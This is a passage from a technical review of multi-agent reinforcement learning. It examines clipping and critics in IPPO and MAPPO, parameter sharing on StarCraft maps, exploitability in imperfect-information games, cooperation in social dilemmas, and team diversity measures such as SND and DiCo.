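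The theorem does not establish the guarantee of steady improvement that Sun and colleagues draw from it. The gains total at most 2ξα, while the penalty is 2Nγξα/(1−γ), which is 99N times as large when γ is 0.99. Both are proportional to α, so smaller steps never make the bound positive. The bound gives a reason to limit the sum of the changes, but the evidence that doing so helps comes from the experiments.

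In those experiments, clipping reduced how much policies changed but did not strictly enforce the limit. On a map with five agents, some ratios exceeded 1.2 with ε at 0.1 and reached 1.6 with ε at 0.3. During the first round of updates, the average changes per agent all stayed below 0.2 with ε at 0.1, but without clipping they spread almost evenly from 0 to 0.8. For a fixed ε, the change summed over agents grew almost in proportion to the number of agents.

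The smallest of the main clipping values, 0.1, gave the best returns on all four maps in that comparison. With 0.5 and 1.0, learning stalled early, especially on the maps with 10 and 27 agents. For those two maps, Sun and colleagues recommend even smaller values, such as 0.08, 0.05 and 0.03. For teams of five and eight, however, 0.01 made the steps too small. These results support tighter clipping for larger teams, but not the exact δ/N rule, because the researchers chose the values by hand.

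They also tried clipping the product of all the agents' ratios, which limits the joint change directly. On the maps with 10 and 27 agents, with ε at 0.1, joint clipping did better than separate clipping, and its lead grew when ε was 0.5. Separate limits may be enough for IPPO to work, but coordinating the limit across the team still helped.

Joint methods can also add variance to policy updates. Le and Ta (2026), in *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates*, studied HAPPO, in which agents update one after another and each update multiplies a shared advantage by the ratios of all the agents that went before. In their worked example, where all agents come to favour the same action, the expected product for the m-th agent is at least 1.5^(m−1)/2, or about 8.5 for the eighth agent and 219 for the sixteenth. When 17 agents jointly controlled a simulated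 humanoid, the variance of the advantage reached a million. Clipping the product improved results in most of the environments they tested. This growth cannot occur in IPPO, because no agent's update contains another agent's ratio.

### What a central critic changes

Sun and colleagues found that IPPO and MAPPO performed similarly on four SMAC maps when the clipping range suited the size of the team. In *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) had already given a theoretical reason to expect small differences between the two kinds of critic. They illustrate it with a breakfast game in which agent 1 picks the food, agent 2 picks the drink, and both receive the same reward.

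| | Milk | Vodka |
|---|---|---|
| **Cereal** | 3 | 0 |
| **Pickles** | 0 | 1 |

Suppose both agents start by choosing at random. An independent critic for agent 1 has one value per food, 1.5 for cereal and 0.5 for pickles. A central critic has one value for each of the four combinations. If agent 2 starts choosing milk nine times in ten, the correct value for cereal rises to 2.7, and the independent critic has to relearn it. The central critic's values for cereal, 3 with milk and 0 without, remain correct. In longer games the central critic's values drift too, but its learning targets are still steadier than the independent critic's.

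The policy update reverses this advantage. Let one parameter control agent 1's probability of choosing cereal, starting at one half. With the standard logistic form, each sampled update is the critic's value times +½ for cereal or −½ for pickles. The four combinations are equally likely:

| Agents' choices | Update with an independent critic | Update with a central critic |
|---|---|---|
| Cereal, milk | 0.75 | 1.5 |
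| Cereal, vodka | 0.75 | 0 |
| Pickles, milk | −0.25 | 0 |
| Pickles, vodka | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| **Average** | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **Variance** | 0.25 | 0.56 |

Both critics move agent 1 towards cereal at the same average rate, but the central critic's updates are noisier. The independent critic has already averaged over agent 2's choices, while the central critic leaves that averaging to the policy update. Lyu and colleagues proved more generally that once both critics have learned their values exactly, the expected updates are equal and the variance with a central critic is at least as large.

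Hidden information adds more variance. In another of their examples, each of two agents sees a random bit. The team gains 10 if each agent names the other's bit, loses 10 if neither does, and otherwise gets 0. An independent critic correctly values every guess at 0. A central critic sees both bits and gives values of 10, 0 and −10, with a variance of 50, but neither agent sees both bits when it guesses.

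Because the two types of critic give the same policy updates on average, they also lead agents to the same suboptimal outcomes. In 50 runs of the climbing game with each type, the agents settled on the safe joint action worth 5, although the central critic could represent the value of the best joint action, 11.

The proof applies less directly to IPPO and MAPPO, because their critics estimate the value of a situation, not of an action. In the breakfast game, both methods would subtract the same baseline from the same reward of 3, 1 or 0, so their updates would be identical. In longer tasks, a critic with more information removes noise from the advantage when used as a baseline, which is the benefit Yu and colleagues expected from central information. But when its estimates stand in for future rewards, it also adds variation from things the agent cannot observe, so the net effect depends on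 the task.

### When the critic sees only the state

In *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) calculated how large the bias of a state-only critic can be in the two-door tiger problem. Their agents listen twice and then open the door that seems safer. Each report of the tiger's position is right 85 per cent of the time, and each round of listening gives a reward of −2.

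If both agents hear the tiger on the left twice, they can be 99.9 per cent sure of its position, and opening the right-hand door together earns 19.93 on average. Listening once more before opening it would be worth about 18. The state-only critic gives listening a value of −18.175, the same as before the agents had heard anything, because it averages over all the histories that can occur in that state.

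In theory, unbiased critics that receive the histories as well as the state have the noisiest updates of all, but in practice they often do best because their values are easier to learn. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) also makes this point.

Bias is probably not the main reason early centralized critics did badly on SMAC. When Lyu and colleagues tested COMA with different critics on SMAC, the state-only critic did best in most scenarios, because units rarely need to remember what they saw earlier.

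A more mundane cause is the treatment of dead units. In SMAC, a dead agent's own observation contains only zeros and its identity, but the global state still describes the battle. Agents are dead in about 20 per cent of the time steps on most maps, so a central critic has to learn values for unusual inputs from little data. Yu and colleagues replaced a dead agent's critic input with zeros and its identity, and MAPPO improved considerably. IPPO's critic already receives such input without special handling.

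### Why the choice of critic often makes little difference

In the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, independent and central critics that used histories performed about equally on most tasks. Independent critics did better in a few:

- In the tiger problem, agents with a central critic learned to open an agreed door immediately, without listening.
- In a maze where agents earn rewards for cleaning new squares, both agents with a central critic took the longer path and ignored the other.
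- In a task where agents must catch a target simultaneously, the central critic fell further behind as the grid grew.

The theory assumes fully trained critics, but in practice critics lag behind the policies. Independent critics are harder to train, which offsets some of the benefit of their lower variance.

*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey et al., 2026) helps to explain why giving a critic more information often matters so little. The study compared IPPO and MAPPO policies that had memory with ones that saw only the current observation, across 37 scenarios including particle tasks, StarCraft-style battles, Overcooked and Hanabi. Memory reliably improved returns in only 43 per cent of the scenarios. Where the current observation is enough, a state-only critic has little bias, and a central critic may have little to add.

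The particle tasks were an exception, since memory helped in all three that the study examined closely. Yu and colleagues had found IPPO slightly behind MAPPO in two of these, both involving communication. However, the test can miss a scenario's need for memory if neither kind of policy discovers a strategy that depends on it.

### Switching off parameter sharing

IPPO's agents share parameters, so its results combine the effects of a local critic and pooled data. Yu and colleagues tested the effect of pooling by giving each MAPPO agent its own policy and critic networks on ten SMAC maps. The table shows the median win rates on seven of the maps, with ordinary IPPO for comparison. The last row averages the medians for all ten.

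| Map | MAPPO, shared networks | IPPO, shared networks | MAPPO, separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 100% | 100% | 99.1% |
| 3s5z | 96.9% | 96.9% | 80.4% |
| corridor | 100% | 98.4% | 82.2% |
| 5m_vs_6m | 89.1% | 87.5% | 44.4% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 84.4% | 82.8% | 37.8% |
| MMM2 | 90.6% | 86.7% | 13.0% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 88.3% | 84.4% | 11.4% |
| **Average of ten maps** | 94.6% | 93.0% | 64.0% |

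Replacing the central critic with a local one lowered performance by less than 2 points on average, while giving each agent its own network lowered it by about 31. On these maps, sharing experience through a common network mattered far more than the extra information in MAPPO's critic.

The experiment does not show why the shared network did better. In a team of six, a shared network learns from six agents' experience at every step, while each separate network learns from one agent's. Yu and colleagues also found that MAPPO's final performance was poor when its batches fell below a critical size, so the separate networks may have had too little data per update. If so, more experience would close the gap, much as Tan's independent hunters eventually matched those that shared a policy. Sharing also makes a tactic that one agent learns, such as attacking the weakest enemy, available to all of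 them at once, and extra data for separate networks might not replace that. Giving each separate network six times as much experience would help to distinguish the two explanations.

The test covered only MAPPO, so separate networks could affect IPPO differently. Studies also use the name IPPO for different versions of the algorithm. In *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025), each agent has its own policy, critic and reward, which is much closer to strict independence than the version that did well on SMAC.

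Clipping is the best-supported explanation for IPPO's lead over older independent learners. Removing it hurt IPPO on every map in the ablation, and two other groups found that looser clipping also hurt performance. These results do not show that independence is sufficient, because clipping also helps MAPPO. The parameter-sharing result rests on a single experiment, but the effect is so large that IPPO's SMAC scores are poor evidence of how well agents learn without pooling their experience.

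## Experiments in competitive and mixed-motive games

Researchers can rank methods on cooperative benchmarks by the team's reward, but opponents in competitive games have no common score. In a symmetric zero-sum game, a policy averages zero reward against a copy of itself whether it is weak or strong, so researchers can learn little about its skill from self-play rewards.

### Measuring success without a team score

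The simplest measure of a policy is its win rate against a fixed opponent, such as a published program. A policy can raise that rate just by learning the opponent's weaknesses. Cross-play reduces this risk by matching each agent with agents from other training runs or methods, but the ranking then depends on which agents are in the pool.

Exploitability doesn't depend on a pool. It measures how much an opponent gains by playing the best possible response to a fixed policy. If J is player 1's expected return in a two-player zero-sum game,

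$$\mathrm{expl}(\pi) = \tfrac12\Big[\max_{\pi_1'} J(\pi_1',\pi_2) - \min_{\pi_2'} J(\pi_1,\pi_2')\Big]$$

The bracketed expression is the duality gap from the convergence theorems, so exploitability is half that gap. Exploitability is zero exactly when the two policies form a Nash equilibrium.

If a rock-paper-scissors player plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25. Always playing rock would average 0, and always playing scissors −0.25. The player's exploitability is therefore 0.25, the most an opponent can average against that policy. A player who always plays the same hand has an exploitability of 1, and one who mixes the three evenly has an exploitability of 0.

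Cross-play can rank the same kinds of player very differently. Suppose five players meet in a round robin, and two of them always play rock:

| Player | Average total over four matches | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Always paper | +1 | 1 |
| Always rock (two players) | 0 each | 1 |
| Even mixture | 0 | 0 |
| Always scissors | −1 | 1 |

The paper player comes first only because the pool contains two rock players.

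Exploitability takes a lot of computation to measure because finding an exact best response means working through the whole game. It is also not very informative in mixed-motive games, where a pair of policies can be bad for both players even if neither could gain by changing its policy alone. For those games, researchers usually report each agent's return or the total return.

### Pong and a game of tag

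Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2021), in *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, compared independent and joint methods on four environments from PettingZoo, a library of multi-agent tasks. They used five seeds and did not tune any algorithm. In Simple Reference, one of two cooperative environments, each agent knows only its partner's target, and IQL needed memory to match the joint methods. In the other, a team version of Space Invaders where both players see everything, IQL did well without memory, but MAPPO scored highest.

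The competitive environment was the video game Pong. After 1.2 million training steps, every algorithm played every other from both sides of the screen, since the right-hand player serves first. Only DRON, a Q-learning method that also models its opponent, and IQL won more than half their games, with IQL a close second. MAPPO and MADDPG, which both use central critics, did worse, but so did IPPO. The result therefore favours IQL in this game more than independent learning in general.

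In every method, one network controlled both paddles, and its input included an identifier for the paddle it was moving. Without the identifier, the network's input didn't show which paddle it was moving, and all the algorithms struggled except MAPPO with memory. Because the network was shared, even the independent learners trained on both players' experience. Lee and colleagues suggest that this sharing helped the independent learners, and that a central critic added little because both players see the whole screen. They tested their agents only against each other, so a specialised opponent might easily beat the best of them.

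The mixed environment was Simple Tag, in which three slow predators chase one fast prey. The predators share a reward for each collision, and the prey loses reward for collisions and for leaving the area. IQL's prey learned to dodge and scored highest of all, but the predators trained with IQL and IPPO did not learn to trap the prey together. Only MAPPO's predators, with or without memory, earned high rewards.

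Lee and colleagues attribute the independent predators' failure to the lack of parameter sharing, which they had turned off in this environment. But MAPPO's predators also had separate networks, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Each method's predators were also scored against prey trained by the same method, so IQL's predators may have scored badly partly because IQL's prey was good. The 2026 predator-prey study by Atif and colleagues has the same ambiguity.

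### Plain self-play in games with hidden information

Games with hidden information are a harder test of independent learning. A predictable policy is easy to exploit, and simple gradient learners can cycle. Many researchers concluded that single-agent algorithms trained in self-play would fail, and built deep-learning versions of three game-theoretic methods:

- Fictitious play repeatedly trains a best response to the average of all earlier policies. Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) is its deep version.
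- Double oracle keeps a pool of policies, finds an equilibrium mixture of them, and adds a best response to that mixture. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) follow this scheme.
- Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) reduces regret separately in every information state, meaning every situation that a player can tell apart from others. Its average strategy converges to an equilibrium. ESCHER is a deep version.

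Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, suspected that ordinary policy-gradient methods had done badly only because researchers had tuned them badly. They started from magnetic mirror descent (MMD), a policy-gradient method that had already done well in such games. It updates the policy by

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[q(a)] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) - \tfrac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t)$$

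where q(a) is the value of action a and KL measures how far apart two policies are. The first term seeks reward. The second keeps the policy close to a reference policy ρ, usually a uniformly random one, and the third keeps it close to the previous policy. PPO has a counterpart to each term, since it seeks reward, adds a bonus for entropy (randomness in the choice of actions) and clips large changes.

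The researchers wrote programs that compute exact exploitability for five games with 6 to 27 million information states each. Leduc hold'em, the small poker game that most earlier studies had used, has 936. One of the five is Liar's Dice, a bluffing game. The other four are versions of tic-tac-toe and the connection game Hex in which players use a 3 × 3 board and can't see each other's moves.

The experiments compared seven algorithms: NFSP, PSRO, ESCHER, the regularisation method R-NaD, and three policy-gradient methods (PPO, its variant PPG, and MMD). Each algorithm trained on every game with 50 hyperparameter settings and three seeds per setting, for a total of 5,250 runs. The five best settings for each algorithm and game then ran again with ten new seeds, adding 1,750 runs. Every run lasted 10 million steps.

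The three policy-gradient methods had the lowest exploitability overall and performed about equally well. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER was never competitive. PSRO did poorly in most games, and its median setting on the four board games had an exploitability of about 0.99 or 1, where 1 means the best response always wins. It succeeded only occasionally, in the ordinary version of hidden-move Hex, where the first player has a deterministic winning strategy. Head-to-head matches gave a similar ranking.

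Deep self-play was less exploitable than the other deep methods but remained well short of equilibrium. As a check on their code, Rudolph and colleagues estimated MMD's exploitability after 10 million steps at about 0.14 in hidden-move tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in the version of Hex where a blocked move costs a turn. A CFR solver that stores a separate strategy for every information state reached 0.0004 and 0.001 in the same games.

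The entropy weight was the most important setting. The policy-gradient methods did best on average with a weight between 0.05 and 0.2, whereas popular code libraries set it between 0 and 0.01. The earlier matching-pennies example shows why this could matter. With a step size of 0.05 and no entropy bonus, the players' distance from equilibrium grows by about 2 per cent per step. A weight of 0.01 barely changes that, but with a weight of 0.2 the distance shrinks by about 2 per cent per step near the equilibrium.

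Rudolph and colleagues say they have not established their hypothesis. Four of the five games are similar, and longer training might change the ranking. They also tested only one method from each game-theoretic family. For PSRO they used the original version, although *Self-Play PSRO* (2022) had already presented a variant that was far less exploitable than the original in Liar's Dice, Battleship and Leduc poker. The experiments show that a single-agent algorithm, with one network playing both sides, can match or beat several specialised methods in these games, but they do not compare independent with joint training.

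### What a better critic adds

Gabriele Farina, a co-author of that study, later used three of its games to test joint training. In *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Fan and Farina (2026) argue that the usual advantage estimator, which adds up one-step errors along a sampled game, is poorly suited to these games.

Matching pennies shows how an opponent's randomness adds noise to advantage estimates. Player 1 secretly chooses heads, and player 2 then chooses heads or tails with equal probability. The true advantage of player 1's choice is 0, but the usual estimate is +1 or −1, depending on player 2's choice, even if the critic is perfect. In single-agent learning, this noise fades as the agent's policy becomes less random, but it persists at an equilibrium that requires mixed strategies.

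Fan and Farina's method, VRPO, has a central critic that gives a value to every action. The method averages over the actions players might take next, so with an accurate critic the estimate in the example is exactly 0. This adds about 5 per cent to the computation. VRPO was more than 15 per cent less exploitable than IPPO, MAPPO, MMD and PPG in all three games, with five seeds each. MAPPO also has a central critic, so access to hidden information alone does not explain the gain, which probably comes from how VRPO uses that information.

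In larger games, Fan and Farina had to rely on cross-play. Dou Dizhu, a three-player card game, has at least 10^53 information states, too many to compute an exact best response. VRPO beat PerfectDou, a strong earlier program trained with MAPPO, by an average of 0.152 points per game over 100,000 deals. This is good evidence that VRPO plays well against PerfectDou, but not that its exploitability is low.

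### Why independent learners defect

When interests only partly conflict, learners can settle on policies that leave everyone worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players cooperates or defects. Both earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. When the partner cooperates with probability q, an independent learner's two values settle at

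$$Q(\text{cooperate}) = 3q, \qquad Q(\text{defect}) = 5q + (1-q) = 1+4q$$

Defecting is better by 1 + q, whatever the partner does. Both players therefore learn to defect and earn 1 instead of 3.

Learners failed in the climbing game because they averaged over partners who were still exploring. In the prisoner's dilemma, their value estimates are correct, and a central critic would not change the result. Defecting earns a player 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects, so it still looks better in a joint table of that player's rewards. Joint training leads to cooperation if it also changes the goal, for example by having one controller maximise the players' total reward.

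Larger groups have the same problem. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, include a team-production game in which agent i earns

$$\pi_i = \frac{1}{n}\,\omega\Big(\sum_j a_j\Big)^{\beta} - c\,a_i$$

Each agent bears the full cost of its effort a_i but receives only 1/n of the extra output it produces. With four agents and the benchmark's settings (ω = 25, β = 0.7, c = 1 and a maximum effort of 50), selfish agents each choose an effort of about 34 in equilibrium and earn about 161. If all four made the maximum effort, each would earn about 205. Pant and Yu report a much lower equilibrium effort, but their value does not follow from the payoff formula.

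Repeating the game makes cooperation possible because players can respond to earlier moves. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. With the payoffs above, cooperating every time is the best response if the discount factor is above 2/3. But learners seldom begin with such a partner. If the partner's actions don't depend on the past, cooperating brings no later benefit, so the learner defects. Once both always defect, neither gains by cooperating alone.

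### Adding opponent awareness

One remedy is for a learner to consider how its own policy will affect what its partner learns next. Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) does this by anticipating the partner's next update. In its simplest form, an independent learner improves V₁(θ₁, θ₂), where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two policies' parameters, and a LOLA learner improves

$$V_1\big(\theta_1,\; \theta_2 + \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)\big)$$

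The added term is the step that the partner would take to raise its own return V₂. Suppose player 1 becomes responsive enough to be 80 percentage points more likely to cooperate after its partner cooperates than after its partner defects. Cooperating lowers the partner's payoff by 1 or 2 points now. With a discount factor of 0.9, player 1's response in the next round adds at least 0.9 × 0.8 × 3 ≈ 2.2 points to the partner's return, so the partner has a reason to learn to cooperate. An independent learner in player 1's position does not account for the benefit of its partner's learning, because that benefit appears only after the partner has changed.

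Foerster and colleagues, who introduced LOLA in 2018, reported that two LOLA learners learned tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, while independent learners did not. LOLA does not help in a single-round game, where the partner's next learning update is towards defection whatever the LOLA learner does. It also requires the partner's policy and rewards, or estimates of them, so a LOLA learner is not strictly independent.

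### Coopetition-Gym

Changing the rewards is another remedy. Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma adds D times its partner's payoff to its own. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3D and defecting is worth 5. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 5D and defecting is worth 1 + D. Cooperating is better whatever the partner does once D is above 2/3.

Pant and Yu built this adjustment into Coopetition-Gym, a set of 20 games in which agents both cooperate and compete. Each game has two to six agents, and at every step each agent chooses how much to cooperate on a continuous scale. The rewards can be private (each agent's own payoff), integrated (own payoff plus a weighted share of the others') or cooperative (the average payoff). The games fall into four classes: interdependence, trust, collective action and reciprocity.

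The researchers trained 16 algorithms and counted seven of them as independent. The seven include LOLA and a method that trains against saved copies of earlier policies, so the group is broader than the usual definition of independent learning. The nine joint methods include QMIX, MAPPO and COMA. The main results use integrated rewards and about ten seeds.

Pant and Yu claim that independent learners match or beat joint methods in games that reward sustained reciprocity, by which they mean the trust and reciprocity classes. Their explanation is that independent learners gradually find reciprocal behaviour from their own rewards, while centralised training destabilises it. They expect joint training to do better in the other two classes. In each class, they compare the best independent learner with the best joint method. The best independent learner was always ISAC, a version of the soft actor-critic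 algorithm, which rewards randomness.

| Class of game | Expected leader | Best joint method | ISAC's lead over it (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | Joint | QMIX | −4.8% (−6.7 to −2.8) |
| Trust | Independent | COMA | +7.7% (+2.8 to +13.1) |
| Collective action | Joint | MASAC | +11.8% (+6.6 to +19.4) |
| Reciprocity | Independent | COMA | −2.9% (−6.8 to +1.5) |

The data fit the claim in two of the four classes. In the reciprocity games, joint training was slightly ahead, by a margin that could be chance. In the collective-action games, where Pant and Yu expected joint training to help, ISAC had its largest lead. Elsewhere in their report, they offer a different explanation, that central critics perform poorly when agents' actions change the relationship between them, for instance by building trust or loyalty. This explanation fits the table better, but they tested neither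 directly.

The returns also cannot show whether agents learned to reciprocate, because the reciprocity games reward an agent more when its partner cooperates above its recent average, which makes reciprocity partly a feature of the payoffs. Pant and Yu checked how the games respond to sudden defection, but they used fixed sequences of actions instead of the trained policies. Comparing the best of seven methods with the best of nine also mixes differences in training with differences between algorithms. Comparing IPPO with MAPPO, or ISAC with its joint counterpart MASAC, in every class would better isolate the effect of joint training.

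There is stronger evidence that the leading type of method can depend on the reward. In 11 of the 20 games, the leading type changed between private and integrated rewards, and in nine of those, independent learners led with private rewards and joint methods with integrated ones. In a game modelled on Apple's App Store, the best independent learner was 8.1 per cent ahead with private rewards, 1.7 per cent behind with integrated rewards and 3.5 per cent behind with cooperative ones. This may be partly because methods such as QMIX were designed for a single team reward.

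### A city-planning board game

Joint training did better in a smaller study of city planning. In *A Gamified Framework for Conflict-Driven Design*, Gao (2025) built a board game in which players with different priorities spend money and reputation on parks, houses and shops. In the first experiment, three players shared a 4 × 4 board. The first weighted the state of the city at 80 per cent and its own resources at 20 per cent, the second weighted them equally, and the third reversed the first player's weights.

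Independent learners settled too early on mediocre strategies, and their returns later fell. MAPPO learned faster and kept its higher returns. The trained agents' total return approached 7,000, about 84 per cent of the best total that a separate search method found.

Gao judged success by the players' total return, which suits a planning tool but does not show whether any one player could do better by deviating. Gao compared the algorithms only by their training curves, without stating the number of seeds, and some runs gave agents shared information. All three players had a stake in the same city, so part of their reward was common. This makes the game closer to Coopetition-Gym with integrated rewards, where joint methods led more often, than to a prisoner's dilemma with private payoffs.

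## Diversity within one agent and between team-mates

Sharing one network helped MAPPO teams learn the StarCraft maps, but it limits how much team-mates can differ. Berenji and Vengerov suspected this limit was why their grid agents did badly after sharing a policy within one world. How much the limit matters depends on the task and the kind of variety it rewards.

Researchers use "diversity" for at least three things. Individual-level diversity is how varied one agent's behaviour is, and PPO's entropy bonus raises it. Team diversity is how much team-mates' behaviour differs in the same situation. Population diversity is how much the members of a pool of partners or opponents differ, and it matters most when an agent has to play with agents it did not train with.

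Terminology varies between fields and papers. In behavioural biology, "individual differences" means consistent variation between animals, although the phrase sounds like variety within one agent. *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues, 2026) uses it in the biological sense. Multi-agent papers also define diversity differently. Many compare policies, meaning what two agents would do if they saw the same thing. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) compares outcomes, meaning how the agents actually divide their effort. Two robots that run the same program but stand in different places can have identical policies and different outcomes.

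### Where the variety lies

An identity from information theory connects the individual and team levels. Suppose n agents face the same situation and agent i chooses its action with probabilities p_i. Let p̄ be the average of these distributions, which is what an observer would record by repeatedly picking an agent at random and noting its action. Then

$$H(\bar p) = \frac1n\sum_i H(p_i) + \frac1n\sum_i \mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,\bar p)$$

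where H is entropy in bits and KL measures how far one distribution is from another. The pooled entropy on the left equals the average entropy of the members plus the information that an agent's identity carries about its action. To check it, write each KL term as the average of log p_i − log p̄. Averaged over agents, the first part gives minus the members' average entropy and the second part gives the pooled entropy.

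Take two agents that must cover two exits, left and right, and succeed only if they choose different ones.

| Team | Chance of going left (agent 1, agent 2) | Pooled entropy | Within agents | Between agents | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flippers | 50%, 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | 50% |
| Leaners | 90%, 10% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits | 82% |
| Specialists | 100%, 0% | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | 100% |

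An observer who saw only the pooled actions could not tell these teams apart. With two actions, the pooled entropy is at most 1 bit, so more randomness within agents leaves less room for specialisation between them. An entropy bonus pushes agents towards choosing both actions with equal probability.

The identity misses coordination through a shared signal that the observer doesn't record. Say both agents see the same coin toss and agree that heads sends agent 1 left and agent 2 right, and tails does the reverse. They always succeed, but each goes left half the time, so the between-agent term is zero. The term returns to 1 bit if the observer also records the coin, so "the same situation" has to include any signal the agents share.

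### What a shared network can represent

If both agents see the same thing and share one network without identifiers, they must go left with the same probability p. They succeed with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. No amount of training can make them specialize, and the network's best policy is p = 1/2.

Separate networks can have different probabilities of going left, p₁ and p₂, and they succeed with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂. Agent 1's gain from a small increase in p₁ is proportional to 1 − 2p₂. If agent 2 leans even slightly to the right, agent 1 does better by leaning left, which strengthens agent 2's reason to go right. A 50/50 choice is the best policy for the shared network, but for separate learners it is an unstable equilibrium where any small difference between them grows. Two independent learners can therefore become specialists without a central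 critic.

Agent identifiers let a shared network avoid this limit. Amir and colleagues also list methods that share only some layers, mask different weights for each agent or generate each agent's weights with another network. Ordinary observations can also be enough for agents with the same network to act differently. In one of Amir and colleagues' tasks, agents had to go to different goals, and teams with separate networks did better than teams with a shared one. With a sensor that detected nearby team-mates, the advantage shrank as the sensor's range grew, because agents with the same network could detect each other and split up.

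### System Neural Diversity and Diversity Control

Entropy treats actions as labels, so steering one degree apart counts as much as steering ninety degrees apart. System Neural Diversity (SND) uses distances instead. Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, define it as the average distance between the agents' policies, over all pairs of agents and a set O of observations:

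$$d_{ij} = \operatorname{mean}_{o}\, W_2\big(\pi_i(o),\pi_j(o)\big), \qquad \mathrm{SND} = \frac{d_{12}+d_{13}+\dots+d_{(n-1)n}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here d_ij is the average distance between agents i and j, and W₂ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For the bell-shaped (Gaussian) action distributions common in continuous control, with independent action dimensions, it is

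$$W_2(\pi_i,\pi_j) = \sqrt{\lVert\mu_i-\mu_j\rVert^2+\lVert\sigma_i-\sigma_j\rVert^2}$$

where μ is the mean action and σ its standard deviation.

Suppose three agents each choose how hard to push to the right. For one observation, agent 1 has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, agent 2 has 0.4 and 0.2, and agent 3 has 0 and 0.5. Agents 1 and 2 differ only in their means, so their distance is 0.4. Agents 1 and 3 differ only in their standard deviations, so their distance is 0.3. Agents 2 and 3 differ in both, so their distance is √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5. The SND for this observation is (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.5)/3 = 0.4.

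Agent 3 pushes right no more than agent 1 on average, but its actions vary more, and SND counts that as a difference. SND would be zero if all three agents had the same mean and the same variability. It would also be zero for any team that shares one network without identifiers, even if the agents took different roles because they saw different things. The number of pairs grows with the square of the team's size, so SND takes a lot of computation for large teams (Ray, 2026, *Graph-SND*).

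Diversity Control (DiCo) sets SND to a chosen level. It builds each agent's policy from a component that all agents share, π_h, and a deviation of the agent's own, π_{h,i}, and rescales the deviations:

$$\pi_i(o) = \pi_h(o) + \frac{\mathrm{SND}_{des}}{\widehat{\mathrm{SND}}}\;\pi_{h,i}(o)$$

DiCo scales the agents' deviations by the target diversity, SND_des, divided by the current diversity of the deviations. If three agents with equal spreads have deviations of 0, 0 and 0.3, the pairwise distances are 0, 0.3 and 0.3, and the SND is their mean, 0.2. For a target of 0.4, DiCo doubles the deviations to 0, 0 and 0.6. For a target of 0, all the deviations become 0 and the agents behave identically.

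DiCo adds no diversity bonus to the reward, so agents learn how to use their required diversity from the task reward alone. Because SND is an average over observations, they can act alike in most situations and very differently in a few. Researchers must choose the target SND, usually by training once at each of several values.

### Football and sparse rewards

Bettini and colleagues used DiCo to compare teams at different levels of diversity in simulated football. The agents shared a reward, communicated with one another and trained with MAPPO against hand-written opponents that gradually grew stronger. In the two-a-side game, teams with a diversity target of 0 usually learned to chase the ball together, while some diverse teams learned to pass. When players could move the ball only by touching it, a target of 0.2 worked best, ahead of 0.1 and 0.5. When they could also kick, the best target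 was 0.75, partly because the larger set of actions let agents differ more.

In the five-a-side game without kicking, diverse teams reached an average score of about 1, meaning they scored in nearly every match, and uniform teams averaged 0.75. In some diverse teams, one player became a goalkeeper, although all five were physically identical. With kicking, teams with separate networks and no diversity target became extremely diverse and failed to learn the task. Their players did not share basic skills such as dribbling, which every DiCo team keeps in its common component.

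The best diverse team then played the best uniform team 10,000 times and won 50.6 per cent of the matches. The rest were defeats or goalless draws, so the margin depends on how many were drawn. Playing so many matches gives a precise measure of the difference between these two teams but little evidence about the training methods, since each method had only three training runs. Both teams had scored almost every time against the hand-written opponents, so at least one uniform run had done far better than the average of 0.75.

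The limits of a shared network were clearer in another version of the game, where players differed in size and speed. The uniform team assigned roles based on where each player started. When the players lined up in random order, the uniform team's players all followed the same strategy, while the diverse team's players kept their roles.

The Pac-Men task tested exploration more directly because its rewards are sparse. Four agents start at a crossroads with food at the end of each corridor, and the team earns a reward only when one of them eats. The agents see only the cells around them, so they all have the same empty view until they reach food. A shared network without identifiers sent all four agents to the same food. Adding identifiers helped, but across six training runs, DiCo teams with a high minimum diversity still learned faster and ended with more reward. Identifiers had already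 made it possible for the agents to divide the labour, so the remaining gap came from the difficulty of learning to do so.

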